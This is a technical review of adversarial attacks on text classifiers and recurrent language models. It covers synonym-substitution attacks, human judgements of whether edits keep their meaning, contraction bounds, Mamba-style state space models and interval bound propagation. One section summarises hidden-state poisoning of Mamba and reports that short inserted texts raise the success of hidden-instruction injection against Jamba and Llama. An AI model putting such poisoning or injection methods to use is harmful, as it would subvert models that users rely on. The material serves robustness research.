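Attacks with similar descriptions can have very different success rates on the same network. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that A2T succeeded on 25.4% of the texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, and TextFooler on 66.7%, although both attacks replace words and try to preserve the meaning. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), TextFooler succeeded against another BERT classifier 92.80% of the time, while TextBugger, which can also misspell words, succeeded 69.35% of the time. The strongest defence tested on that data lowered these rates to 54.61% and 44.55%.

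Attack success rates also vary for the LSTM that Singh and colleagues tested. Their accuracy figures imply that A2T overturned about 50% of its correct answers on film reviews, BAE 68% and GAversary 91%. Any one of these rates would be misleading as a measure of the LSTM's vulnerability unless reported with the permitted replacements, the limit on their number and the effort spent on the search. A rate may be high because the edits wreck the text, or low because the rule is too strict or the search too weak for the attacker to find much. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) concludes from HotFlip and later work that tests of text classifiers must also consider whether the edits preserve meaning, read fluently and are valid. The attacks above rely for most of these checks on embedding distances and language models, which accepted both "per screen" and "stopped being pants".

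## Whether edited inputs keep their meaning or function

An attack on a text classifier exposes a mistake only if the edited text still deserves its original label. When no formal rule determines the label, this has to be checked by some means other than the network itself. Readers are the natural judges of an edited film review, while an edited computer program can be run to see whether it still does its job.

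### Asking people

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 film reviews, altered by their synonym attack, as positive or negative. The volunteers' answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also rated how much 100 altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues describe as a small difference, though it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

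Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested whether people thought the attack of Alzantot and colleagues on an LSTM preserved the meaning of the text. They also tested TextFooler, a greedy synonym attack, on BERT. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and paid for ten ratings of each on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Raters saw the two texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, which is on the "disagree" side of neutral. Both were below the pass mark of 4 that Morris and colleagues had set.

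They attribute some of the better results to the wording of earlier surveys. People tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words, as "the film is good" and "the film is bad" do. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, had asked two judges per task whether the altered sentence was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original.

The 92.3% and the 2.70 can both be right, because an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Singh and colleagues illustrate their attack by turning "green grapes are very tasty" into "green apples are highly tasty". The sentence is now about a different fruit but is still positive, so a sentiment classifier should keep its answer, while a program that sorts reviews by product should change it. An edit can also keep the meaning and change the correct label. Morris and colleagues point out that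 replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) describes a much larger survey, with 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. All the texts were reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and for each gave the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. They then tried to pick out the changed words in four more altered texts, and finally compared those four with the originals. FGA in the table is a faster version of the attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

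| Attack | Readers gave the original label (%) | Readers suspected a computer (%) | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 21.4 | |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 1.7 |
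| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 1.7 |

Across all nine attacks, 28.1% of readers' answers differed from the original label. Readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement, though Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute all of it to the edits. Alzantot and colleagues had no such baseline, so their 92.3% agreement on edited texts may be as high as it would have been on the originals.

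Readers were worst at identifying the original label in texts edited by BAE and CLARE, where they did little better than chance, yet these texts were among the least suspicious. Both attacks use a language model to find words that fit the context, so they can replace "good" with "bad" and reverse the meaning while the sentence still reads naturally.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words an attack had changed and whether readers still gave the text its original label. Readers found texts with more changes less clear and more suspicious, but limiting the number of changes did not protect the label.

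Other surveys found better results. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that more than 80% of successful examples kept their sentiment for each of four automatic attacks, including BAE, compared with only 58% of those written by people. The study averaged several ratings per text, which hides individual errors but can't explain the gap between surveys for BAE. If three readers are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, but if each is right 55.4% of the time, the majority is right only 58% of the time. The choice of texts may matter more, since one bad replacement affects a short review more than a long one.

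### Setting the filters by human judgement

Attacks use automatic filters because nobody can ask ten people about every candidate. Morris and colleagues looked for filter settings that people would agree with. The filters rely on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In one survey people judged whether swapping one word for another generally preserves meaning, and in another they judged whole passages at five levels of sentence similarity. The researchers then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between sentences at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Attack success on BERT collapsed:

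| Data | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5 | 7.2 | | |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1 | 14.8 | | |

The attack's success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. The word filter mattered most. Without it, success rose again to between 53% and 87%, whereas dropping the grammar checker changed success by less than two points. A weak search is probably not the reason for the fall, because on the short film reviews the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues, under the same filters, ran BERT about 160 times as often and still succeeded only 12.0% of the time.

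Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. For sentiment, this probably overstates BERT's robustness. The new filters are meant to preserve meaning, which is a stricter condition than preserving the label, and they also reject any harmless synonym whose similarity falls below 0.9. In the larger survey, readers gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 88.8% of unaltered ones. Even if readers guessed blindly whenever the label was unclear, more than 90% of the texts must have kept a clear label to produce that figure. Most of TextFooler's successes on reviews therefore seem to be real mistakes by the network, even if the sentences are clumsy. This inference is rough because the survey used a different network and sampled evenly across amounts of change, but the share of short film reviews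 on which BERT can be fooled with the label intact is likely to be much closer to 87% than to 11%.

Some edits counted as successful attacks change the meaning of the text. In one of ten randomly chosen examples that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative to positive, which is hard to call an error. Training on such texts with their old labels may also lower accuracy. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to BERT's training data, accuracy on normal reviews fell, whereas adding only the 825 examples that passed the stricter filters raised it slightly. Neither set made BERT noticeably more robust.

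### Why automatic filters err

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, so a single word has less influence the longer the text is. Take a crude encoder that adds up one vector per word, where all the vectors have length 1 and those of different words stand at right angles. If a text has $n$ different words and the attacker replaces one of them with a new word, the similarity is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

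For $n = 50$ this is 0.98, so a filter set at 0.98 would let "good" become "bad" in any text of 50 words or more. Inserting "not" gives a similarity of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$, which passes the filter in texts of 25 words or more. Real encoders account for word order and context, but they still have this weakness to some degree. TextFooler and BAE reduce it by comparing only the changed word and the seven words on either side.

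Filters on single words have trouble with words that have several senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet, a dictionary database that PWWS uses, lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend", and "urge" and "advocate" for another. PWWS does not distinguish between these senses. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 of its word replacements in news items and found that only about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% belonged to another sense.

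The other common sources of replacements did worse. There was an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense among 30 candidates from the adjusted embedding that TextFooler uses, and 0.08 among 30 that BERT suggested for a blanked-out word. Chiang and Lee probably reject some harmless replacements, because they count only synonyms listed in WordNet and use a program to decide which sense applies. Readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues still gave the original sentiment to 74.8% of PWWS texts.

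Fluency filters measure how probable the words are under a language model, usually by perplexity, which is low when each word is easy to predict from its context. "The film was not good" is about as predictable as "the film was good", so perplexity cannot distinguish an edit that keeps the meaning from one that reverses it. Perplexity also varies with the kind of text. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), texts from genetic-search attacks had perplexities of 98 to 138 on long film reviews and 292 to 357 on single sentences from reviews, so one cut-off could not work for both.

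Grammar checkers detect violations of fixed rules, so they can miss edits that change the meaning. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" without breaking any of those rules. Grammar checkers also miss real errors. Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool, the checker Morris and colleagues used, overlooks most wrong verb forms. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers who saw the originals alongside said that the edits had introduced errors in 40.6%.

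Two more of their findings on grammar look doubtful. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less likely to suspect a computer when they saw grammar errors (44.6%) than when they saw none (73.0%), and that they saw fewer errors in texts with more changes. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, then readers were in fact more likely to suspect a computer when they saw errors, and they saw more errors in texts with more changes. This would also explain why BERT-ATTACK appears to have the fewest errors when readers see the altered text alone and the most when they see it beside the original.

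Since then, researchers have started to use large language models as judges. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a Gemini model with two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether two texts meant the same, kappa was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. The model was therefore about as good a substitute for a human judge as a second person. But all three figures are well below 1, so some of the disagreement comes from the question itself. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade texts from five attacks on BERT, and the fluency scores on film reviews ranged only from 28% to 38%.

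*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) returned to human evaluation because earlier work had found that automatic scores agree poorly with human judgments. Two annotators saw each original with two altered versions and chose the one that kept the meaning better. Such comparisons are easier to make consistently, but they only rank attacks, because the better of two versions may still have the wrong meaning.

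### One letter or one "not"

Even if the attacker can change only one character, the edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. Changing "t" to "w" turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", which is grammatical and fluent but expresses the opposite opinion. Inserting "not" into a news item usually doesn't change its topic, though, so a topic classifier should keep its answer even when a sentiment classifier should change it.

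When an edit changes the meaning of an image generator's prompt, the change is easy to see in the picture. *ProTIP* (2024) gives the example of "a red ball" and "a red bell". In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues let an attacker change up to two characters in captions, which turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas". The generator drew the altered captions correctly, so counting these pictures as failures would penalise it for following the text it was given.

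They therefore adopted a rule from earlier work that forbids edits that create new English words. Their program counts the dictionary words before and after an edit and accepts the edit only if the count falls. Changing "not" to "now" fails because the count stays the same, while changing "bear" to "bexr" passes. The rule wrongly allowed "grass" to become "grads" and "surf" to become "smurf", because the dictionary lacked both new words. It also wrongly rejects a doubled space, which no reader would mind.

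The rule made a large difference in training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the text half of CLIP, a model that gives pictures and captions comparable embeddings, to keep a caption's embedding steady under one-character edits. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name with the closest embedding. Training without the rule lowered its accuracy on pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%, probably because the model had learned to treat different words as the same. With the rule, the final model reached 72.6%, and its accuracy on news items under a one-character attack still rose from 44.5% to 63.2%. This attack did not have to follow the rule, so some of the remaining failures may be edits that changed the text's meaning.

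*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, an earlier paper with the same first author, Abad Rocamora, cited Morris and colleagues for its claim that limits on edit distance describe well what a model should withstand. But Morris and colleagues list edit distance as only one of four possible constraints, along with meaning, grammar and not arousing suspicion, and they did not test whether limiting it preserves labels.

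### What the attacker needs

In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected that a computer was behind 60% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that text that sounds wrong is no real threat, because fake news, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) must get past people as well as filters. This is convincing for a message that pretends to come from a bank, but less so for spam that advertises pills. The sender needs only a few buyers and the reader only has to understand the offer, so the message is still spam even if its grammar is bad.

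Morris and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't need to hide the edits. People who download an illegally copied document know that someone has altered it and don't care, as long as they can read it. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker, however, needs correct grammar. In both cases, the original label must still be correct for the edited text, because otherwise a changed prediction would not be a mistake. Fluency and inconspicuousness are extra conditions, and a study should impose them only if its attacker needs them.

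### Programs that must still run

Some recurrent classifiers label a program as malicious or benign from a log of its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. An edit preserves the program's function only if the edited program runs and does what it did before, and no reader can tell this from the edited log.

Suppose a harmless program copies a file, and its log lists these calls: open the first file, read it, open the second, write to it, close both. If the program also asks for the time and ignores the answer, the log gains an entry and the file is still copied. If the program skips the write or replaces it with another call, the file is not copied. A reasonable perturbation set for such logs therefore allows certain insertions and forbids deletions and substitutions. The set is one-sided, since the longer log is a permitted version of the shorter one but not the other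 way round. The unused request for the time plays the same role as the dummy letter in the protocol language of Khmelnitsky and colleagues.

Allowing only insertions still leaves a large set of possible edits. Inserting ten copies of one harmless call into a log of 100 calls that doesn't already contain it can produce $\binom{110}{10}$, or about 47 trillion, different logs. Some insertions can also change the program's behavior. For example, an extra read moves the program's position in the file, so the next read returns different data.

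The network's input is the program's log, but an attacker can change only the program, which produces a new log when it runs. Editing the log directly may create one that no program could produce, for instance if it shows a read from a file before the file is opened.

Running an edited program shows definitely what it did on that run, while readers cannot be as definite about whether an edited text keeps its meaning. However, the run does not show how the program behaves on other inputs, and no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Someone also has to specify what counts as the same behaviour. For example, if an edited program starts without crashing but no longer copies a file as it should, a test that checks only for crashes will miss the change.

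The judges also differ in how much they can check:

| Judge | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | The correct label of every string in its language | Anything outside a language with exact rules |
| Readers | The label, meaning and naturalness of a sample of texts | Borderline cases, and all the texts nobody has read |
| Automatic filters and language-model judges | Nothing for certain, but they can screen many candidates | Whether a particular edit changed the label |
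| Test runs | Whether a program did its job on the inputs tried | Its behaviour on all other inputs |

Paying people to judge every text in a perturbation set is too expensive. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per answer and collected ten answers per pair. At that price, judging every single-word substitution in the 71-word text from earlier would cost about 426,000 dollars. Test runs are cheaper, but at one second each, the 47 trillion logs would take about 1.5 million years. Readers and test runs can confirm that an adversarial example found by a search is genuine. To prove that none exists, researchers must first define the perturbation set by a rule, such as a list of synonyms or harmless calls. The proof is meaningful only to the extent that the edits this rule allows preserve the input's meaning or function.

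## How one edit travels through the recurrent state

A recurrent network processes an edited string in the same way whatever rule defines the permitted edits. Its hidden states match those for the original string until the edit. The edit changes the state, and the network reads the unchanged rest of the string from this different state. Each later symbol may shrink or enlarge the difference between the states for the original and edited strings.

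### The contraction argument

Write $F_x(h)=\varphi(Wh+Ux+b)$ for the state that follows $h$ when the network reads the symbol $x$. The network is contractive if there is a factor $\rho<1$ such that

$$\|F_x(h)-F_x(h')\|\le\rho\,\|h-h'\|$$

for every symbol $x$ and all states $h$ and $h'$. Let $d_0$ be the distance between the original and the edited state just after the edit, and $d_k$ the distance after $k$ more symbols, which are the same in both strings. Then

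$$d_k\le\rho\,d_{k-1}\le\rho^2d_{k-2}\le\dots\le\rho^k d_0.$$

For $\rho=0.9$ and $k=50$, at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the difference remains. An Elman network with tanh is contractive if $W$ never stretches a vector by more than $\rho$, because the slope of tanh is at most 1. If the factor is above 1, the bound grows instead ($1.1^{50}$ is about 117). Errors accumulate in the same way in bounds computed step by step.

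The argument covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The update doesn't depend on a symbol's position, so shifting the rest of the string by one place makes no difference. Guarantees that compare inputs position by position are affected by the shift. *R2DN* (2025), for example, describes recurrent networks for continuous signals that are contractive by design and also satisfy a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the total change in the output is at most $\gamma$ times the total change in the input. With one-hot symbols, a single substitution changes the input by $\sqrt2$. Turning 0101… into 1010… over 200 symbols takes only two edits but changes the input by 20, so the bound allows a far larger change in the output than for one substitution.

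Contraction can guarantee robustness without a search over possible edits. Take a tanh network with 128 numbers in its state, so two states are at most $2\sqrt{128}\approx 22.6$ apart. Suppose $\rho=0.9$ and the output layer never enlarges a difference. After 52 shared symbols, the scores of two strings differ by less than 0.1. Even if an attacker rewrites all of the first 148 symbols of a 200-symbol string, the score therefore changes by less than 0.1.

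But this also means the first 148 symbols have little effect on the output. If a film review gives its verdict in the first sentence and then retells the plot, reversing the verdict would barely change the network's score. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) derives a corresponding bound for training. With contraction factor $\lambda$, ignoring everything more than $k$ steps back changes the gradient by at most an amount proportional to $k\lambda^k$.

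### Edits that the network must not forget

When the task is to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, changing any one symbol changes the correct answer, much as in the parity grammar. A network that solves this task at every length must keep the states for the original and edited strings far enough apart for its output layer to distinguish them, however many symbols follow the edit. If the states start at distance 1 and the output layer needs a gap of 0.01, a network with $\rho=0.9$ can maintain that gap for at most 43 further symbols. No $\rho$ below 1 is enough for all lengths.

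*Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proves this kind of limit for an even simpler language, $ab^*$, which is one a followed by any number of b's. The strings abbb…b and bbbb…b differ only in the first symbol. After that symbol, the network applies the same update $F_b$ at every step. A contractive $F_b$ has exactly one fixed point, a state that reading b leaves unchanged, and both runs converge on it. A continuous output function gives nearly equal values for nearly equal states, so on long enough strings it can't output 1 for abbb…b and 0 for bbbb…b.

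The proof requires strings of unbounded length. Paaßen and colleagues point out that a contractive network can in principle succeed on any finite set of strings. Solving parity on 200 symbols with the gap of 0.01 would require $\rho$ to be at least about 0.977.

The effect of a harmless edit can still fade in a network that isn't contractive everywhere. The toy network from the beginning, $\tanh(3h+3x)$, almost triples a small difference in state when it reads a 0 near state 0, but multiplies it by about 0.03 near state 0.995. Changing the second 1 in 0101000 to a 0 therefore moves the state by only 0.005, and the difference shrinks to 0.00015 one symbol later. Changing the only 1 in 0001000, which does change the correct label, leaves a difference above 0.99 to the end. Lowering the weight on the old state from 3 to 0.9 would make the network contractive, but it would then wrongly reject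 0001000, because its state would drop to 0.47 three symbols after the 1.

*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports a similar pattern in trained networks. The networks were trained with noise added to their recurrent neurons, and their hidden states formed separate clusters. Reading a symbol moved all the points in one cluster into a single cluster, so small differences did not build up, but a difference between clusters could last. The networks were therefore stable against internal numerical noise, but an edit to the string can still move the state into another cluster, and whether it should depends on the language.

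LSTMs can represent parity, but they are biased towards less sensitive functions. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) measured block sensitivity, which counts the separate groups of bits that change the output when flipped. Random functions of seven bits averaged about 4.5, and LSTMs with random weights were consistently lower. Transformers may have a stronger bias of this kind. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) trained both architectures on randomly labelled bit strings, and the LSTMs learned more sensitive functions. Random labels don't define a correct answer for a flipped string, so the higher sensitivity can't be judged as good or bad here.

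### State space models

Recurrence has returned to language modelling in state space models such as Mamba. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, write their update as

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+\Delta_t\,b_t(x_t),\qquad y_t=c_t(h_t).$$

Each new state depends linearly on the old one, which lets computers process a long sequence in parallel. In Mamba, $A_t$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, so each number in the state shrinks by its own factor before the new token adds its contribution. Mamba computes these factors from the current token, so that token determines how much of the old state remains, from almost none when the factors are near 0 to almost all when they are near 1.

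If an edit leaves a difference $h_0-h_0'$ in one such layer, the difference after $k$ unchanged tokens is exactly $A_k\cdots A_1(h_0-h_0')$. Wang, Cai and colleagues prove the corresponding result for very small changes: the influence of token $s$ on output $t$ falls at least as fast as a multiple of $e^{-\kappa(t-s)}$, where $\kappa$ grows with $\log(1/A_{\max})$ and $A_{\max}$ is the largest factor. The theorem doesn't determine how fast the influence falls in practice. With factors of 0.9, almost nothing remains after 100 tokens, while with 0.999 about 37% remains after 1,000. In Mamba models of several sizes, the measured influence fell exponentially even before training, so the decay can't come only from the training text. Adding layers can extend the distance over which an edit affects the output.

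*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that no state space model with nonnegative factors recognises parity at all lengths with finite precision. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues extend the proof to non-diagonal matrices and show that a negative factor avoids the problem. Their network keeps its state when it reads a 0 and applies $h\mapsto -h+1$ when it reads a 1, so each 1 switches the state between 0 and 1. Multiplying by −1 preserves the size of any difference between two states. They trained diagonal models on strings of up to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 bits. Models with factors from 0 to 1 scored no better than chance, while those with factors from −1 to 1 scored perfectly.

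*An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) shows that the impossibility also depends on how the computer stores numbers. It holds for floating-point numbers but fails for unsigned integers. For example, if 8-bit integers wrap round from 255 to 0, multiplying by 255 has the same effect as multiplying by −1, so starting from 0, $h\mapsto 255h+1$ alternates between 0 and 1 without any negative factor.

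### Early and late changes in trained networks

Before Mamba existed, experiments had found that an LSTM's memory of earlier text fades with distance. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) truncated, shuffled and replaced the earlier text that an LSTM used to predict the next word. The LSTM used about 200 tokens of context on average. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect on its predictions, but replacing those words with others did, so the network had kept the rough topic of the distant text but not its word order. An edit that reverses the meaning of a distant sentence by reordering its words would therefore probably have little effect on the predictions. These results may partly reflect the task, since the next word depends mostly on recent ones.

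Wang, Cai and colleagues compared early and late changes directly. They turned each 32×32 picture in CIFAR-10 into a sequence of 1,024 pixels, read row by row, and trained small three-layer networks to classify the sequences. At test time they replaced some of the pixels with random noise. H3 and RWKV in the table are further relatives of Mamba, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Network | No noise | First 32 pixels | Middle 32 | Last 32 | First 96 | Last 96 |
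|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 51.5 | 12.6 | 64.7 | 9.8 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 40.5 | 15.0 | 46.0 | 13.8 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 60.3 | 56.9 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 49.8 | 53.5 | 37.0 | 43.1 |

Noise in the bottom row of the image reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to chance for ten classes, while noise in the top row hardly affected it. All three recurrent models were more vulnerable to noise at the end of the sequence, but H3 lost only 8.5 points compared with Mamba's 55, so the severity depends on the architecture. The transformer was more vulnerable at the start. Mamba also lost 16 points when the noise was in the middle, with 480 pixels still to read, so its memory reaches much further back than a constant decay factor of 0.9 would allow.

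This result is partly due to the position of the readout, because the networks classified each picture from the output at one extra token after the last pixel. Wang, Cai and colleagues chose this arrangement to expose the bias, and they acknowledge that averaging over the whole sequence is generally more robust. They call the test an adversarial attack, but the noise was random. A search for the most damaging pixels could lower any of these accuracies, including those for the first row.

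They also tested models on text by hiding a false statement in a long document and asking about it afterwards. A Mamba model with seven billion parameters retrieved the statement less reliably when it was near the beginning, while a transformer of similar size did equally well regardless of the statement's position. One of their remedies fixes one factor at 1 and another at 0. This raised the average accuracy of a four-layer Mamba from 71.6% to 93.4% on a task of recalling paired items. But a factor of 1 also preserves the full effect of any early edit, so a model with better recall is not necessarily more robust.

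In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) added noise to 60-day records of market data. The strongest noise raised Mamba's squared error from 0.0018 to 0.0325, while a transformer's barely changed. The fast gradient sign method also hurt Mamba more. However, neither model could usefully predict returns, and Roy and colleagues warn against reading the comparison as a ranking of robustness. A model that gives nearly the same forecast for every input will look steady under noise. The perturbations were also numerical, so the results are weak evidence about insertions or substitutions in a string.

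### Overwriting the state with a short insertion

Contraction protects a network from early edits, but an attacker can also use it to erase early information. If an attacker appends the same short text to two documents that state different facts, and the tokens of that text have small contraction factors, the two states become almost equal. The network then loses the information that distinguished the documents. With a factor of 0.3 at each step, six tokens leave less than 0.1% of the difference between the states.

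Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, searched for such texts. They found six tokens that left the state of Mamba's first layer pointing in nearly the same direction whether or not a document came before them (cosine similarity 0.997). But most texts optimised for this purpose harmed the model's answers less than ordinary sentences did, so overwriting the first layer's state is not enough to disrupt the answers.

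Their main test gave a model the abstract of a scientific paper, then a short inserted text, six unrelated abstracts and true-or-false questions about the first. The insertion leaves the first abstract untouched, so the correct answers stay the same. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors:

| Model | Type | No insertion | Range over seven insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.017–0.200 |
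| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004–0.138 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Mostly Mamba layers, some attention | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |

Mamba's accuracy above chance fell by 62% on average, which is less than eight percentage points because it started only about 12 points above chance. Five of the seven insertions had a statistically significant effect. Pythia, which matches Mamba in size and training data, scored too close to chance to show a fall. SmolLM3 was unaffected, but it had also been trained to follow instructions, and Le Mercier and colleagues knew of no openly available Mamba of that size with similar training. The comparison fits their explanation that the weakness comes from the recurrent state, but it doesn't isolate recurrence from the other differences between the models.

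The effect also varies among recurrent models. The same seven insertions sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the score of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, but a targeted search found others that lowered it to chance. None of the seven harmed Jamba's score, perhaps because its attention layers can still access the original tokens. One optimised insertion did lower Jamba's score to chance, but it did the same to Pythia, which has no recurrent state to overwrite.

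Jamba did worse in a separate test with instructions hidden in the text. The attacker's success score against Jamba rose from 0.49 to 0.74 when similar insertions came before the hidden instruction. The score rose from 0.40 to 0.51 for a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters and fell from 0.27 to 0.17 for one with 70 billion. Since the two transformers' scores moved in opposite directions, size and training affect the result, and Jamba's larger rise may not be due to its recurrent layers alone.

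## Proving robustness by computing bounds through the recurrence

When an attack fails, a better search might still succeed. Running the network on every permitted text would show whether any attack can succeed, but there are far too many texts to check. If each word of a 71-word film review has eight permitted alternatives, the attacker can write $9^{71}$ texts, or about $5.6\times10^{67}$.

The contraction argument needs no search, but it works only for networks in which the effect of earlier inputs fades. Other methods apply to any recurrent network. At each step, they use the bounds from the previous step to compute new bounds that contain the hidden state for every permitted text.

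### Pushing a box through every step

The simplest such method is interval bound propagation, which keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network. It works as follows:

1. For each position in the text, take the lowest and highest value of each embedding coordinate among the permitted words. These ranges form a box. With "good" at (0.8, 0.3) and "fine" at (0.7, 0.5), the box runs from 0.7 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second.
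2. Compute the range of $Wh+Ux+b$. If the box for the state has centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, and the box for the word has centre $m$ and half-widths $s$, the result has centre $Wc+Um+b$ and half-widths $|W|r+|U|s$, where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs.
3. Apply tanh to both ends of each range. Since tanh always rises, the results are the ends of the new range, which goes into step 2 for the next word.
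4. After the last word, compute the range of every label's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted text can change the answer.

An LSTM also multiplies numbers. The range of a product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four values obtained by multiplying each endpoint of one range by each endpoint of the other, so a gate between 0.4 and 0.6 times a number between −1 and 2 gives a range from −0.6 to 1.2. The whole calculation takes roughly as much computation as running the network on the text twice.

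The toy network $\tanh(3h+3x)$ accepts strings containing a 1. Suppose the attacker may change the second 1 in 0101000 to a 0, so the box for that symbol is [0, 1]. The state after it lies between 0.9949 and 1, and the next 0 narrows the range to between 0.9949 and 0.9951. The final range is far above the threshold of 0.5, which proves that the answer cannot change. If the attacker may instead change the only 1 in 0001000, the final range runs from 0 to about 0.995, so there is no certificate. A certificate would be wrong here because this edit changes the correct label.

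### Why the boxes grow too large

A box gives a range for each number but does not record how the numbers depend on each other. If two hidden units both compute $\tanh(x)$ for the same $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5, each has the range [−0.46, 0.46]. Subtracting one range from the other gives [−0.92, 0.92] for the difference, although the true difference is always 0.

In a recurrent network, a loose range at one step makes the range at the next step looser. For example, a network without tanh might have a state of two numbers and a matrix $W$ that rotates it by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. This network is contractive with $\rho=0.9$, so after ten steps only 35% of any difference between two states remains. But every entry of $W$ has absolute value 0.64, so each new half-width is 0.64 times the sum of the two old ones. If the old ones are equal, both grow by 27% per step, and after ten steps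 the box is 11 times as wide. Intervals can therefore fail on a network that the contraction argument easily proves stable. Putting tanh back keeps the ranges between −1 and 1, but a box that fills this whole range gives no information about the state.

The first box is already too large, since it contains points such as (0.8, 0.5) that match neither "good" nor "fine". Still, it is much smaller than the box for the edit ball described earlier, which had to cover the whole vocabulary at every position. The method is workable for words because the lists of alternatives are short.

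Despite these errors, the computed range always contains the true one, so the method never certifies an input that isn't robust. It may fail to certify an input that is robust, so a failure to certify doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

### Training on the bounds

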